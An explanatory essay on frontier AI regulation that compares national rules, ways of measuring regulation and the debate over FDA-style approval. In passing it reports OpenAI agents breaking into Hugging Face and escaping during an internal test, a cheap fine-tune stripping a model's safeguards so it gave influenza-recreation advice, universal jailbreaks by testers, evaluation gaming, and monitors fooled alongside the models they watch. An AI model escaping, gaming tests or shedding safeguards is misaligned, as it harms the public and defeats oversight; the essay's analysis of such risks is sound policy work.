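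No UK regulator is responsible specifically for frontier models. In July 2024 the government promised binding requirements for developers of the most powerful models, but it then repeatedly postponed the bill.

Britain's AI Security Institute, founded in November 2023, is one of the world's most experienced government testing teams. It tests whether models can help with hacking or with chemical and biological weapons, often before their release. By December 2025 it had tested more than 30 models and had found a way around the safeguards of every system it tried to break. Developers give it access voluntarily. If it finds something alarming, it can tell the company and the government, but it can't delay the launch.

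### Training, internal use and release

European law covers some AI development before release. A developer may have to notify the Commission while it is still training a model, and the Code of Practice calls for risk assessment during development. But these duties are meant for models that will go on the market. The Act's preamble says they should not apply to a model used only internally, if that use isn't essential to a product or service for others and doesn't affect people's rights in the EU. SB 53 covers internal use more explicitly.

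South Korea's safety duties cover a system's whole life, but the law targets companies that supply AI or use it in their products and services. China's filing rules apply to services offered to the public and affect training only through the data checks. Britain and Japan have no binding rule that specifically covers training a frontier model or using it internally. Privacy and copyright law can apply to training in all five places.

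| Instrument | EU | China | South Korea | Japan | United Kingdom |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approval before release | None for general-purpose models; outside checks for some high-risk systems from December 2027 | Yes in practice for public chatbots, mainly for content | None | None | None |
| Licensing of people or sites | None for AI developers | General internet permits | None for AI developers | None for AI developers | None for AI developers |
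| Continuing standards with inspection | Safety duties above 10^25 operations; officials can test models | Content and data rules; officials can inspect services | Safety duties from 10^26 operations, with further criteria; ministry can investigate | Voluntary guidance; government can investigate harm | Existing regulators only; voluntary model tests |
| Disclosure and incident reporting | Notice of large models, training summaries, serious incidents | Filing and labels | Labels and safety results | No binding AI rule | No binding AI rule |
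| Liability after harm | General law, with new rules for software | General law | General law | General law | General law |
| Trade control | Yes, including Dutch chipmaking machines | Yes, including rare earths | Yes, for sensitive technology | Yes, including chipmaking machines | Yes, for sensitive technology |
| AI rules before release | Some during training; internal use largely exempt | Data checks if a public service follows | Some, for companies that supply AI | None binding | None binding |

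## Can the amount of regulation be measured?

Researchers can count the words in regulations, estimate what companies spend to comply, or compare regulators' staff and powers. Regulations on drugs and aviation contain far more words than those on computing. But none of these methods has a category for frontier AI, and each misses some of the rules that matter most to AI companies.

### Counting "shall" and "must"

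The best-known word count is RegData, a database launched in 2012. Its software searches the Code of Federal Regulations, which collects the rules of US federal agencies, for five terms: "shall", "must", "may not", "required" and "prohibited". Each occurrence counts as one restriction. Al-Ubaydli and McLaughlin (2014), in *RegData*, preferred this method to counting pages in the *Federal Register*, the government's daily record of new and proposed rules, which sometimes contains hundreds of blank pages. The White House's *Promoting Prosperity through Regulatory Reform* (2026) reports that RegData's count of federal restrictions grew from about 400,000 in 1970 to 1.1 million in 2024.

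The next step is to work out which industries the restrictions affect. The code has thousands of parts, each usually about one program or subject. Machine-learning software estimates the probability that each part is relevant to each industry, after training on documents that name the industries they cover. As McLaughlin, Nelson and Powers (2022), in *RegData U.S. 4.1 User's Guide*, explain, multiplying a part's restrictions by that probability gives the industry's share. Here is how it would work for chipmaking in an imaginary code with only three parts:

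| Part | Restrictions | Estimated relevance to chipmaking | Weighted count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air pollution from chip factories | 100 | 0.9 | 90 |
| Exports of sensitive goods | 1,000 | 0.3 | 300 |
| Airline safety | 2,000 | 0.01 | 20 |
| Total | 3,100 | | 410 |

Most of chipmaking's count of 410 comes from the export rules, so it depends heavily on the software's estimate of how relevant those rules are. If that estimate were 0.1, the count would fall to 210, even though no rule had changed.

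### Drugs, airlines and chips

Ince and Ozsoylev (2024), in *Price of Regulations*, used RegData 4.0 to study whether regulatory costs affect stock returns. They averaged each industry's weighted count over time:

| Industry | What it includes | Average weighted restrictions |
|---|---|---|
| Chemical manufacturing | Drugs | 64,575 |
| Air transportation | Airlines | 42,829 |
| Transportation equipment manufacturing | Aircraft and cars | 25,914 |
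| Food manufacturing | Packaged sandwiches | 9,702 |
| Machinery manufacturing | Chipmaking machines | 1,623 |
| Computer and electronic product manufacturing | Chips | 1,161 |
| Data processing and hosting | Data centers | 317 |

Air transportation had 37 times as many restrictions as computers and electronics. Tegmark could also cite food manufacturing, which had about 31 times as many restrictions as data processing.

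These categories are broad. The one that includes drugs, for example, also includes pesticides, paint and plastics. A ranking with narrower categories, the Mercatus Center's *The McLaughlin-Sherouse List*, put drugmaking and scheduled airlines among the ten most regulated industries of 2014. Chipmaking, software and restaurants were not on the list.

The newest version, RegData 6.0, covers 1970 to 2025 and sorts rules into much narrower industries, according to QuantGov, the project that publishes it. Its most detailed industry codes separate chip factories from other electronics plants, and software publishers from newspapers. But the software has had trouble sorting rules into narrow categories. *Regulatory Accumulation in the Manufacturing Sector*, by McLaughlin, Nelson and Sherouse, used an earlier version to examine the narrowest manufacturing industries and found that the most regulated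 was gum and wood chemicals, which includes turpentine. It had more than 92,000 restrictions, while the whole chemical industry had about 100,000. One rule can apply to many industries, but turpentine makers probably don't face nearly every rule written for chemicals, and the software probably failed to separate one chemical business from another.

McLaughlin, Gilbert and colleagues (2023) acknowledged in the *RegData U.S. 5.0 User's Guide* that accuracy had suffered when industries were defined narrowly, and they went back to broader ones. For an average industry, the software still found only half of the relevant test documents, and about a third of those it picked were irrelevant. The guide also warns researchers not to mix industry figures from different versions.

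Errors in the relevance estimates matter most for an industry with few rules of its own. The code has more than a million restrictions, so adding one percentage point to every estimate would give computers and electronics about 10,000 more restrictions, roughly nine times its count in the table. The direction of the gap between airlines and chips is believable, but I would not rely on the figure of 37.

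### What one "must" is worth

Three possible rules show the trouble with treating every restrictive word alike:

| Rule | Restrictions counted |
|---|---|
| A company must label AI images, and the label must be visible. | 2 |
| A company may not train a frontier model. | 1 |
| It is unlawful to train a frontier model. | 0 |

The labeling rule would cost a developer very little, while either ban would end its main business. Researchers writing for the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, say that weighting these rules equally is one of three major problems with using such data to measure companies' costs. The other two are that the federal code leaves out agency guidance and that it leaves out state rules.

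Those omissions include most of the rules in dispute for AI companies. SB 53 is a state law and the FTC Act's ban on deceptive conduct is in a federal statute, so neither is in the code of agency regulations. Liability for chatbots comes largely from courts. The Commerce Department's letter about Fable 5 did not change the code, so it added nothing to the count.

Federal counts also miss rules for other industries, such as the state and local health codes that sandwich shops follow and the detailed objectives for flight software, which are in a private standard. RegData has a separate series for states, and in an early edition the Mercatus Center counted 307,636 restrictions in New York's regulations. QuantGov's 2023 count of state statutes came too early to include SB 53.

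Agencies can also lower the count by moving a rule without relaxing it. The federal count fell by 5,606 in 2022, which surprised RegData's researchers. They traced most of the drop to two Environmental Protection Agency actions that removed 9,678 restrictions from the count by moving requirements into outside documents that the code refers to. Companies still had to follow those documents.

Export controls are in the Code of Federal Regulations, so RegData counts them. But they apply to exporters of almost anything, and the software could assign them to wholesalers or machinery makers when the company most affected is Nvidia. RegData 4.0 stops in 2020, two years before the first broad controls on AI chips, so its low figure for computers and electronics excludes them.

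### Who built RegData, and who has checked it

RegData comes from George Mason University's Mercatus Center, which generally favors less regulation. The center's page on the most regulated industries begins with a warning that heavy regulation reduces entrepreneurship and job opportunities. The 2014 paper introducing the database did not go through Mercatus's standard review, but an academic journal published a version in 2017.

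The method is open, and anyone can rerun it with different words or categories. Mercatus's politics don't make the counts wrong, but they matter more when people interpret the results, because a high count can look like a high cost and the database doesn't measure benefits. The 1962 law that required companies to prove their drugs work led to many more restrictions, but RegData doesn't measure whether patients were better off.

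The most useful outside check of RegData is Simkovic and Zhang's *Measuring Regulation* (2019), which tested it against three events whose effects were fairly clear: a 2005 law that loosened rules for oil and gas companies, the tightening after the Deepwater Horizon oil spill in 2010, and the Dodd-Frank financial reforms of the same year. RegData gave mixed results and had particular trouble detecting deregulation. Simkovic and Zhang were not neutral, because they were proposing a rival measure, which passed all three tests. But their explanation makes sense, since an agency often has to add words to a rule to exempt someone from it.

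McLaughlin, who conceived RegData, also thinks it is not enough by itself (*Can Trump's Regulatory Reforms Be Measured?*, 2026). The Trump administration reported 646 deregulatory actions over eight months of fiscal 2025, but only 218 affected the federal code, and McLaughlin found that the code's restrictions fell by 0.87%. He also notes that agencies can change inspections, permits and penalties without changing the code's text. The FDA did this unintentionally when it fell behind on food inspections.

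### Paying people to comply

Simkovic and Zhang's measure is based on the share of an industry's wages that pays for regulatory work. To calculate that share, they searched a Labor Department database of the tasks people in each occupation perform for words such as "compliance", "safety" and "law". They then removed false matches and estimated how much of each occupation's work was regulatory.

In their example, an industry has two workers. One earns $20 an hour and does no regulatory work, while the other earns $40 and spends a quarter of their time on it. The industry therefore pays $10 of its $60 hourly wage bill for regulatory work, or about 17%.

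Real figures are much lower, averaging 0.17% across industries between 2002 and 2016. Financial and energy businesses had some of the highest scores, while 81 industries scored zero in 2016. The researchers deliberately used a strict test that counted only 20 occupations, mostly legal and compliance jobs.

A later study, *The Cost of Regulatory Compliance in the United States* (Trebbi, Zhang and Simkovic, 2023), used confidential records from about 1.2 million workplaces and counted a broader set of occupations. It estimated that the average firm spent between 1.34% and 3.33% of its wage bill on regulatory work from 2002 to 2014. The higher figure includes tax compliance. The lower one is about eight times the average in the 2019 draft. The two averages aren't strictly comparable, but the difference shows how much the estimate depends on which jobs researchers count.

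This approach has an advantage over word counts because it can reflect state laws and lawsuits as well as federal rules, all of which lead companies to hire lawyers and compliance staff. In the 2023 study, different versions of the estimate implied between 49% and 121% of the compliance hours that government agencies had predicted.

The index would still be a poor way to rank chipmakers or AI developers. Simkovic and Zhang acknowledge that it can miss rules that mainly require companies to buy equipment. In a chip factory, that equipment includes scrubbers that clean exhaust and cabinets that contain toxic gas. The index can also miss an outright ban, because a company that closes a business no longer needs anyone to keep it compliant.

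An engineer who tests an AI model to meet SB 53 would probably appear in the data as a software developer, and the 2019 version counts none of a software developer's pay as regulatory. High researcher salaries at AI developers also distort the result. Suppose a company has 50 compliance employees who earn $200,000 each and 1,000 researchers who earn $1 million each. The compliance employees receive about 1% of its wages. If the researchers earned $200,000 instead, that share would be almost 5%, even though the company had the same rules and compliance staff.

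The data also end before frontier models existed, though the study's finding about company size may be less outdated. Firms with about 500 employees spent a larger share of wages on compliance than the smallest or largest firms. The researchers attribute this partly to exemptions for small companies and partly to economies of scale in large ones. SB 53 also exempts smaller developers from most of its duties.

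### Staff, inspections and fines

A rule may change very little if nobody enforces it, so the table below compares the regulators themselves, using approximate figures from 2024 to 2026. It includes the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American nuclear power plants and is a common model for proposals to license AI.

| Regulator | Staff | Annual budget | Inspection powers | Maximum civil fine |
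|---|---|---|---|---|
| FDA | About 20,000 before layoffs in 2025 | $7 billion | Can enter factories | Varies; about $10 million, before inflation, for repeated failures over required drug safety studies |
| FAA | 45,000, with 7,000 to 8,000 in safety oversight | More than $20 billion, with less than $2 billion for safety oversight | Can enter factories and airlines | $75,000 per violation for a large company |
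| NRC | 2,800 | Just under $1 billion | Keeps inspectors at every nuclear plant | About $370,000 per violation per day |
| BIS | 500 to 600 | $235 million | Can audit exporters; needs foreign governments' cooperation to check buyers abroad | Twice the value of the sale, or about $374,000 if that is higher |
| CAISI | Probably dozens | Up to $10 million in 2024 | None; tests models by agreement | None |
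| EU AI Office | 140, with 36 in model evaluation | Part of the European Commission's budget | Can demand documents and test models; can enter premises for some products | 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |

An agency's total staff can be misleading. Most FAA employees direct air traffic or maintain the equipment for it, and play no part in approving aircraft. Comparing the number of staff with what they oversee is more useful. The NRC has about 30 employees for each of the roughly 95 operating US reactors, although some of them work on waste, medical materials or new designs. The EU AI Office sent its first formal requests to more than 30 companies, so it has about one model evaluator for each company.

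BIS is even smaller relative to its job. In early 2025 it had about a dozen officers stationed abroad to check whether buyers were using American goods as they had promised. That probably helps explain why estimates of chip smuggling are so much larger than the cases that reach court.

Judged only by maximum fines, AI looks more tightly regulated than aviation. California can seek up to $1 million for a violation of SB 53, more than 13 times the FAA's limit. In September 2025 the FAA proposed fining Boeing $3.1 million, equal to about 25 minutes of its 2024 revenue, for hundreds of quality violations, including some connected with the panel that blew off a 737 MAX.

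But the FAA had already cost Boeing far more by limiting how many 737 MAX aircraft it could build. A regulator that can withhold permission doesn't need large fines to make a company take its rules seriously. AI developers need no such permission from California, so the state's fines matter more.

It can also be hard to decide which agency to count. CAISI tests frontier models, but the Commerce Department used BIS's powers to stop Fable 5, so counting only CAISI would make the government look powerless over AI. Most BIS employees work on other goods, though, and including them all would greatly exaggerate how many officials are watching AI.

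## Are there good reasons to regulate AI development less than drugs or aircraft?

There are good reasons to regulate AI development differently from drugs and aircraft, but weaker reasons to regulate it less. A frontier model has many uses, there is no agreed test that would prove it safe, and a ten-month review could take longer than the model stays at the frontier. These are reasons not to copy the FDA's procedure, but they don't show that a developer should be the only judge of whether its model could help cause a catastrophe.

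### An FDA for AI

In October 2026, Geoffrey Hinton, a computer scientist and Nobel laureate, called for an FDA-style approval system for AI (Shibu, *The ‘Godfather of AI’ Wants an FDA-Style Approval Process*, 2026). He said drugmakers do about a billion dollars' worth of work to convince the FDA, and that AI companies should face at least that requirement (IT之家, *AI教父”辛顿提议AI行业建立FDA式审批机制*, 2026). The White House had already ruled this out in July, when its outgoing AI adviser, Sriram Krishnan, said there would be no formal licensing (PYMNTS, *White House Adviser Says Trump Won't Create 'FDA for AI'*, 2026).

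Max Tegmark and Dean Ball debated the idea at length in late 2025, in an exchange transcribed in The Cognitive Revolution's *Superintelligence*. Ball is a former White House adviser who helped write the Trump administration's AI plan. In June 2026, after the debate, he announced that he was joining OpenAI, according to The Cognitive Revolution's *Dean Ball, on Joining OpenAI*, so he now has a financial interest in the question.

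Under Tegmark's plan, the government would list the harms it won't accept, such as helping terrorists make biological weapons. A company would have to show, with numbers, that its model was unlikely to cause them, and experts with no financial stake would decide whether it had done so. Translation software would face very light requirements, and systems that design DNA would face much heavier ones. Tegmark would be happy to start with a single rule requiring companies to make a good quantitative case that their models won't overthrow the US government.

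He supported this with thalidomide, but wrongly said that the drug had harmed more than 100,000 American babies. The actual history supports his argument better. Frances Kelsey kept thalidomide off the American market because the company's evidence was poor, without knowing that the drug caused birth defects. Her case shows that regulators can prevent harm they haven't predicted if they can demand evidence.

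Another proposal relies more on inspectors. *A Safety and Security Framework for Frontier AI* (2026) would have federal agencies sort models into hazard levels within six months, much as the government already sorts nuclear facilities and laboratories that handle germs. Each level would have required safeguards, and independent examiners working inside the companies would check them.

### Can the rules wait until someone uses the model?

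Ball compares a model to a computer. He says a sandwich shop probably uses several computers to get its ham and bread, and nobody regulates those computers as ham-delivery equipment. He prefers rules at the points where harm becomes physical. For example, someone who wants to make a virus may need to order DNA, so the companies that make DNA can screen their orders.

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor, computer scientists at Princeton, take a similar view in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology*. They point out that a developer can't know every setting where customers will use its model, so it can't manage the risks of each one.

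This argument is convincing for hiring, lending and medicine. A hospital knows far more than OpenAI does about how its doctors will use a program. But rules on customers don't help when no customer is involved. OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face during an internal test, and only OpenAI could have prevented their escape.

Ball seems to accept part of this. He and the legal scholar Ketan Ramakrishnan argued for regulating large developers as companies, instead of regulating particular models or uses (Ball and Ramakrishnan (2025), in *Entity-Based Regulation in Frontier AI Governance*). That approach could cover internal use.

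Ball also worries that a regulator for a general-purpose technology would end up regulating everything. He said it would not trouble him much if the Supreme Court voted on whether each new model was likely to take over the world. But he fears a panel that also considers jobs, because established businesses and unions could use it to block a useful model. Tegmark agreed that this could get very political. Legislators can, however, write a narrow list of risks. California's definition of catastrophic risk, for instance, leaves out job losses.

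### How would anyone judge the evidence?

Ball objected that nobody can prove a negative. He said the FAA asks Boeing for positive statements about an aircraft's parts, such as what a turbine blade is made of, rather than proof that the aircraft will never crash. He doubted that anyone could yet write such positive statements for AI.

Tegmark's answer was a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a stated purpose. British regulators already use safety cases for nuclear plants and offshore oil rigs. Suppose a company claims that its model won't give a novice significant help with a biological weapon. The case might look like this:

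| Step in the argument | Evidence | What a reviewer would ask |
|---|---|---|
| The model lacks the necessary skill | Novices attempt harmless laboratory tasks with and without it | Did the testers try hard enough to draw out its abilities? |
| If it has the skill, safeguards keep users from getting at it | Hired experts try to break the safeguards | How skilled were they, and how long did they have? |
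| If the safeguards fail, the company will notice and respond | Monitoring records and drills | How fast, and can the company still withdraw the model? |

The company needs only one of these steps to hold completely, but a careful reviewer would want more than one, in case the evidence for one turned out to be wrong. If the company has published the model's weights, the third step is useless and the second is weak. *Systemic Regulation of Artificial Intelligence*, by Arbel, Tokson and Lin, describes an experiment in which researchers spent about $200 on extra training to remove the safeguards from a Meta model that had cost an estimated $5 million to train. The model then gave advice on recreating the 1918 influenza virus. A reviewer should therefore judge an open model as if it had no safeguards.

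Even a large test can miss rare failures. If hired experts make 3,000 attempts to get past a filter and all of them fail, the true success rate could still be as high as about 1 in 1,000, at the usual 95% confidence level. At that rate, a million similar attempts by criminals would succeed about 1,000 times. A drug trial with 3,000 patients can miss a rare side effect for the same reason, but attackers, unlike patients, search for failures and tell each other what works.

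Companies can also learn to pass a test without making a better product. Dave, Truong and colleagues (2026), in *The AI Evaluation Ecosystem*, simulated a market in which AI developers competed for high scores. Keeping the test questions secret brought scores closer to what users experienced on most tests, but widened the gap on a few. The model was simplified, so it only suggests what could happen, but a regulator that relied on one fixed exam would probably have the same problem.

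Testing is still useful because reviewers can catch weak evidence. But a pass would mean much less for a frontier model than for a drug, and the public might not realize it.

### What the older tests take for granted

Daniel Carpenter, a Harvard political scientist who has studied the FDA, and his student Carson Ezell examined the comparison in *An FDA for AI?*. The paper defines approval regulation as a required minimum of experiments plus a license that depends at least partly on the results. Carpenter (2024) argues that a simple version would fit frontier AI badly because the product is hard to define, nobody can put reliable odds on the harms, and the risks may spread from one system to another.

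| | What its testing assumes | Does that hold for a frontier model? |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | The product stays the same, treats a stated disease and has a measurable effect | Rarely; developers keep changing models, and customers find new uses |
| Aircraft | Engineers know how parts fail and can trace each failure | Partly for the surrounding software, hardly at all for the weights |
| Nuclear reactor | A few large sites depend on a material that is hard to obtain | Partly for training, but anyone can copy finished weights |

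An important method for showing that aircraft are safe doesn't transfer reliably to AI. Regulators expect airliners to be designed so that their systems fail catastrophically less than once in a billion flight hours. Such failures are far too rare to measure in test flights, so engineers calculate the rate. If two independent systems each fail once in 100,000 hours, both will fail in the same hour about once in 10 billion hours. An AI developer might likewise have a second model watch the first. But if the two models learned from similar data, the same trick could fool both, and multiplying their failure rates would underestimate the risk that both fail at once.

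Tegmark preferred the nuclear example. He said that before a company can start building a reactor, the law requires it to calculate that the risk of a meltdown is below one in 10,000 years. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission uses a similar figure for serious core damage, but as a guideline. The United States had licensed dozens of reactors before 1975, when researchers finished the first full calculation of this kind. Until then, regulators relied on wide safety margins, backup cooling and strong containment buildings. This suggests that a government can license a dangerous technology before it can calculate the risk, if it requires barriers that limit the damage. For AI, those could include running tests on computers that can't reach the internet.

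A loose analogy can still be useful. In *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, Hatz (2025) reviewed 43 works that draw on nuclear history and found that many use it to identify what would not work for AI.

### How much would waiting cost?

Ball, quoted in Willison (2026), says developers earn back the cost of a model in the few months after release, before competitors catch up, so every week of delay reduces their earnings. A ten-month review like the FDA's would ruin that business. A 30-day review would do much less damage, especially if every developer had to wait, because rivals' next models would also arrive a month late.

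The public would also lose less from a delay than first appears. *An FDA for AI Would Make America Less Safe* argues that a delayed model could do more harm than a delayed drug, because it could hold back the whole economy. But a company waiting for a new model can keep using the old one and loses only the improvement, whereas a patient with an untreatable disease has no treatment while the FDA deliberates.

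Delays could add up if the rule also covered internal use, because developers use each model to help build the next. With a one-month wait before each of six generations, the sixth would arrive six months late. That is a real drawback, but internal use is also where safety campaigners most want a check. A skeptic of new regulation in *Previewing the Debate Over Frontier AI Regulation* (Lorica, 2026) says it is practical in principle to evaluate internal models before they help develop their successors, but he asks who would set the criteria and who would decide that a model was safe enough.

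Rapid development also means that approval can go out of date. A finding about an AI system may become misleading within days or weeks, according to Brundage and colleagues, whose many co-authors include both Ball and Bengio. They recommend auditing the whole company, including its security and its internal use of models, with automatic monitoring between audits. At the highest of their four levels of assurance, auditors could rule out serious deception by the company, but nobody yet knows how to carry out an audit at either of the top two levels.

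### Lives lost to caution, and lives saved by it

Opponents of approval requirements often say that people die because the FDA holds back medicines. *Trump should keep AI free from bureaucratic control*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, names several, including Ebvallo and High-Dose Spinraza. This list doesn't show whether the FDA was wrong to hold them back, but there is better evidence.

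In 2008 the economist Tomas Philipson and three colleagues studied what happened after drug companies began paying the FDA fees in 1992 to speed up its reviews. They estimated that patients gained between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life from getting drugs sooner, and lost at most about 56,000 years to drugs that were later withdrawn as unsafe. So the FDA had probably been too slow, and it became faster while still requiring approval.

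Caution in approving drugs also seems more justified for some diseases than for others. In 2019 Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat calculated how much risk of approving a useless drug the FDA should accept. The usual limit is 2.5%. They recommended about 25% for pancreatic cancer, which kills most patients quickly, and less than 2% for prostate cancer.

The benefits of approval are harder to count, because nobody records the people a rejected drug would have injured. Thalidomide allows a rough estimate. West Germany had about 5,000 affected babies and less than a third of America's population, so at the same rate the United States would have had around 15,000. Regulators can also miss dangers. The FDA approved the painkiller Vioxx in 1999, and its maker withdrew it five years later because it caused heart attacks.

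Ball accepts that drugs need testing before people take them, but he argues that the FDA's methods have kept medicine tied to an old idea of disease. Large trials measure the average effect on many patients, while a modern cancer treatment may suit only one. He fears that early AI rules would preserve today's mistaken assumptions in the same way. This is a good reason to review any AI law often, as California must do with its definitions, but a weaker reason to have no law, because Congress and the FDA have changed drug approval many times.

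### Who would benefit?

Large companies can afford lawyers and delays that startups often can't. An approval rule limited to frontier models would spare most startups, because they don't train any. But it could protect the leaders from a newcomer that had found a cheaper way to catch up. Narayanan and Kapoor add that if only a few models are available, one flaw can affect everyone who relies on them, as computer worms once spread through Microsoft Windows.

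The Cato Institute (2026) predicts that an AI version of the FDA would punish companies the government dislikes. The Commerce Department's treatment of Anthropic in June makes this believable, but Commerce acted without an approval law. *Leviathan Waking* (Ball, 2026) illustrates the problem with a parable about a country that has a large drug industry and no FDA. A company releases a valuable but risky drug, some patients end up in hospital, and the government, which has no procedure to follow, bans the drug indefinitely. An agency with published standards can also abuse its power, but a company can at least sue it for ignoring those standards.

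Ball proposes that the government certify independent auditors to check whether each developer follows its published safety framework, according to SmarterX. A pending bill would also have auditors judge whether the safeguards were adequate, though companies could ignore their advice (Transformer's *The best AI bill yet may not get far*). Auditors could hire experts faster than an agency can. But if developers choose and pay their auditors, those auditors may face the same pressure as the Boeing employees who checked the 737 MAX for the FAA.

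### China

Ball told Tegmark that slowing down while others did not would badly hurt the United States. Tegmark replied that there are two races. One is to build useful tools that people control, which he said requiring approval would hardly affect. The other is to build a superintelligence nobody can control, and he thinks China's leaders would forbid it because they would lose power too. His evidence was thin, mainly a story Elon Musk had told him about a meeting with Chinese officials. Ball admitted that he didn't really know what losing the race to China would mean.

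A more practical objection is that an American rule can't keep a foreign model off the internet. In the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, Kapoor and Narayanan argue that publicly available models trail the best ones by only a few months, so it is more urgent to strengthen hospitals, power grids and DNA screening. They are right that society needs those defenses anyway. But a few months can be enough to fix the worst software flaws, and they accept that early government testing could give defenders that time. Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, also recommends using the gap to prepare. Kapoor and Narayanan's argument is strongest against the idea that requiring approval would permanently keep a dangerous ability out of the wrong hands, and it applies less to the risk of a model escaping from its own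 developer.

### Why regulate chips but not approve them?

There is no serious campaign to require safety approval for AI chips, because a chip's danger depends on what people run on it. The same Nvidia chip could help find a cancer drug or train a hacking model, and regulators couldn't predict which by testing the chip in a laboratory.

Chips attract regulators because they are physical objects, a few companies make the best ones, and a frontier training run needs many thousands of them. Hatz describes proposals to control chips much as governments control the uranium and plutonium needed for bombs. One of these, "Chips for Peace," would have a group of countries regulate frontier AI at home, share its benefits, and restrict chip supplies to countries that stayed out.

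The comparison with uranium is only partly right, because the amount of uranium needed for a bomb doesn't halve every year or two, whereas AI developers keep finding ways to get the same ability from less computing. Toner writes that a task that once needed a world-class computing cluster can often run on a laptop with a high-end gaming chip a couple of years later. Chip controls can therefore delay a rival or help a government find large training runs, but they can't contain an ability for long.

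### Before or after the first disaster?

Ball thinks the United States usually gets regulation right by waiting. People use a new technology, courts deal with the injuries, and standards grow out of experience. In an interview with Robert Wiblin, he said government in a democracy is "sort of meant to be reactive." Tegmark agrees that this approach worked for cars and fire, but says it can't work for a technology whose first serious accident might be the last. He compares AI to hydrogen bombs, which people are banned from buying, not just sued for using. Ball accepts that lawsuits can't handle disasters on that scale, but he disputes how likely such disasters are.

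When the host asked for the chance that AI would kill much of humanity or take permanent control, Ball said 0.01% "or something like that". He later wrote that he had made the number up on the spot. Tegmark put the chance at more than 90% if governments did nothing. He cited a calculation by his MIT group that one popular method of controlling a superintelligence would fail 92% of the time even in the best case. The group's 2025 paper is less definite. It simulated oversight as four games, in which the weaker overseer's chance of success ranged from about 9% to 52%.

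Such different numbers lead to different policies. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $1,000 trillion and an approval system would halve the risk. The system would then be worth $50 billion on Ball's figure, perhaps less than it would cost, and $450 trillion on Tegmark's. Narayanan and Kapoor reject calculations like these because there are no past cases to count and no reliable theory to work from. They also doubt the danger itself, because they expect companies to test AI on minor jobs before trusting it with important ones.

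Arbel and colleagues draw the opposite conclusion from the same uncertainty. If nobody knows the odds, they argue, governments should choose the policy whose worst outcome is least bad, a rule called maximin. This favors caution if the worst outcome is extinction. But caution has bad outcomes too. Ball fears a society in which a small group controls the most powerful AI and everyone else depends on it, and he thinks licensing would make that more likely. If extinction is worse, as most people would say, maximin still favors requiring approval, but only if approval makes extinction less likely.

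Developers' own warnings should carry some weight. Dario Amodei's estimate of a 25% chance that things go very badly is also a judgment rather than a measurement, but he has better information than most people and a commercial reason to sound calm. Some critics suspect that such warnings are meant to advertise powerful products or invite rules that hurt smaller rivals. Even so, it would be strange for a drug company to give odds like that and then sell its product without an outside review.

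Ball has changed his mind before in response to evidence. He opposed SB 1047 in 2024 because he wasn't convinced that the next models would be dangerous. Then OpenAI released o1, which reasoned through problems step by step and was much better at biology and hacking. He later supported SB 53, and he also said he would back a required test if experts could define a sensible one.

His timetable is harder to defend. In the debate he guessed that by about 2030 an AI would have largely solved mathematics and would be speeding up AI research itself. He expected safety standards to develop gradually over the next decade or longer, and when Tegmark asked whether they might come after superintelligence, he said they might.
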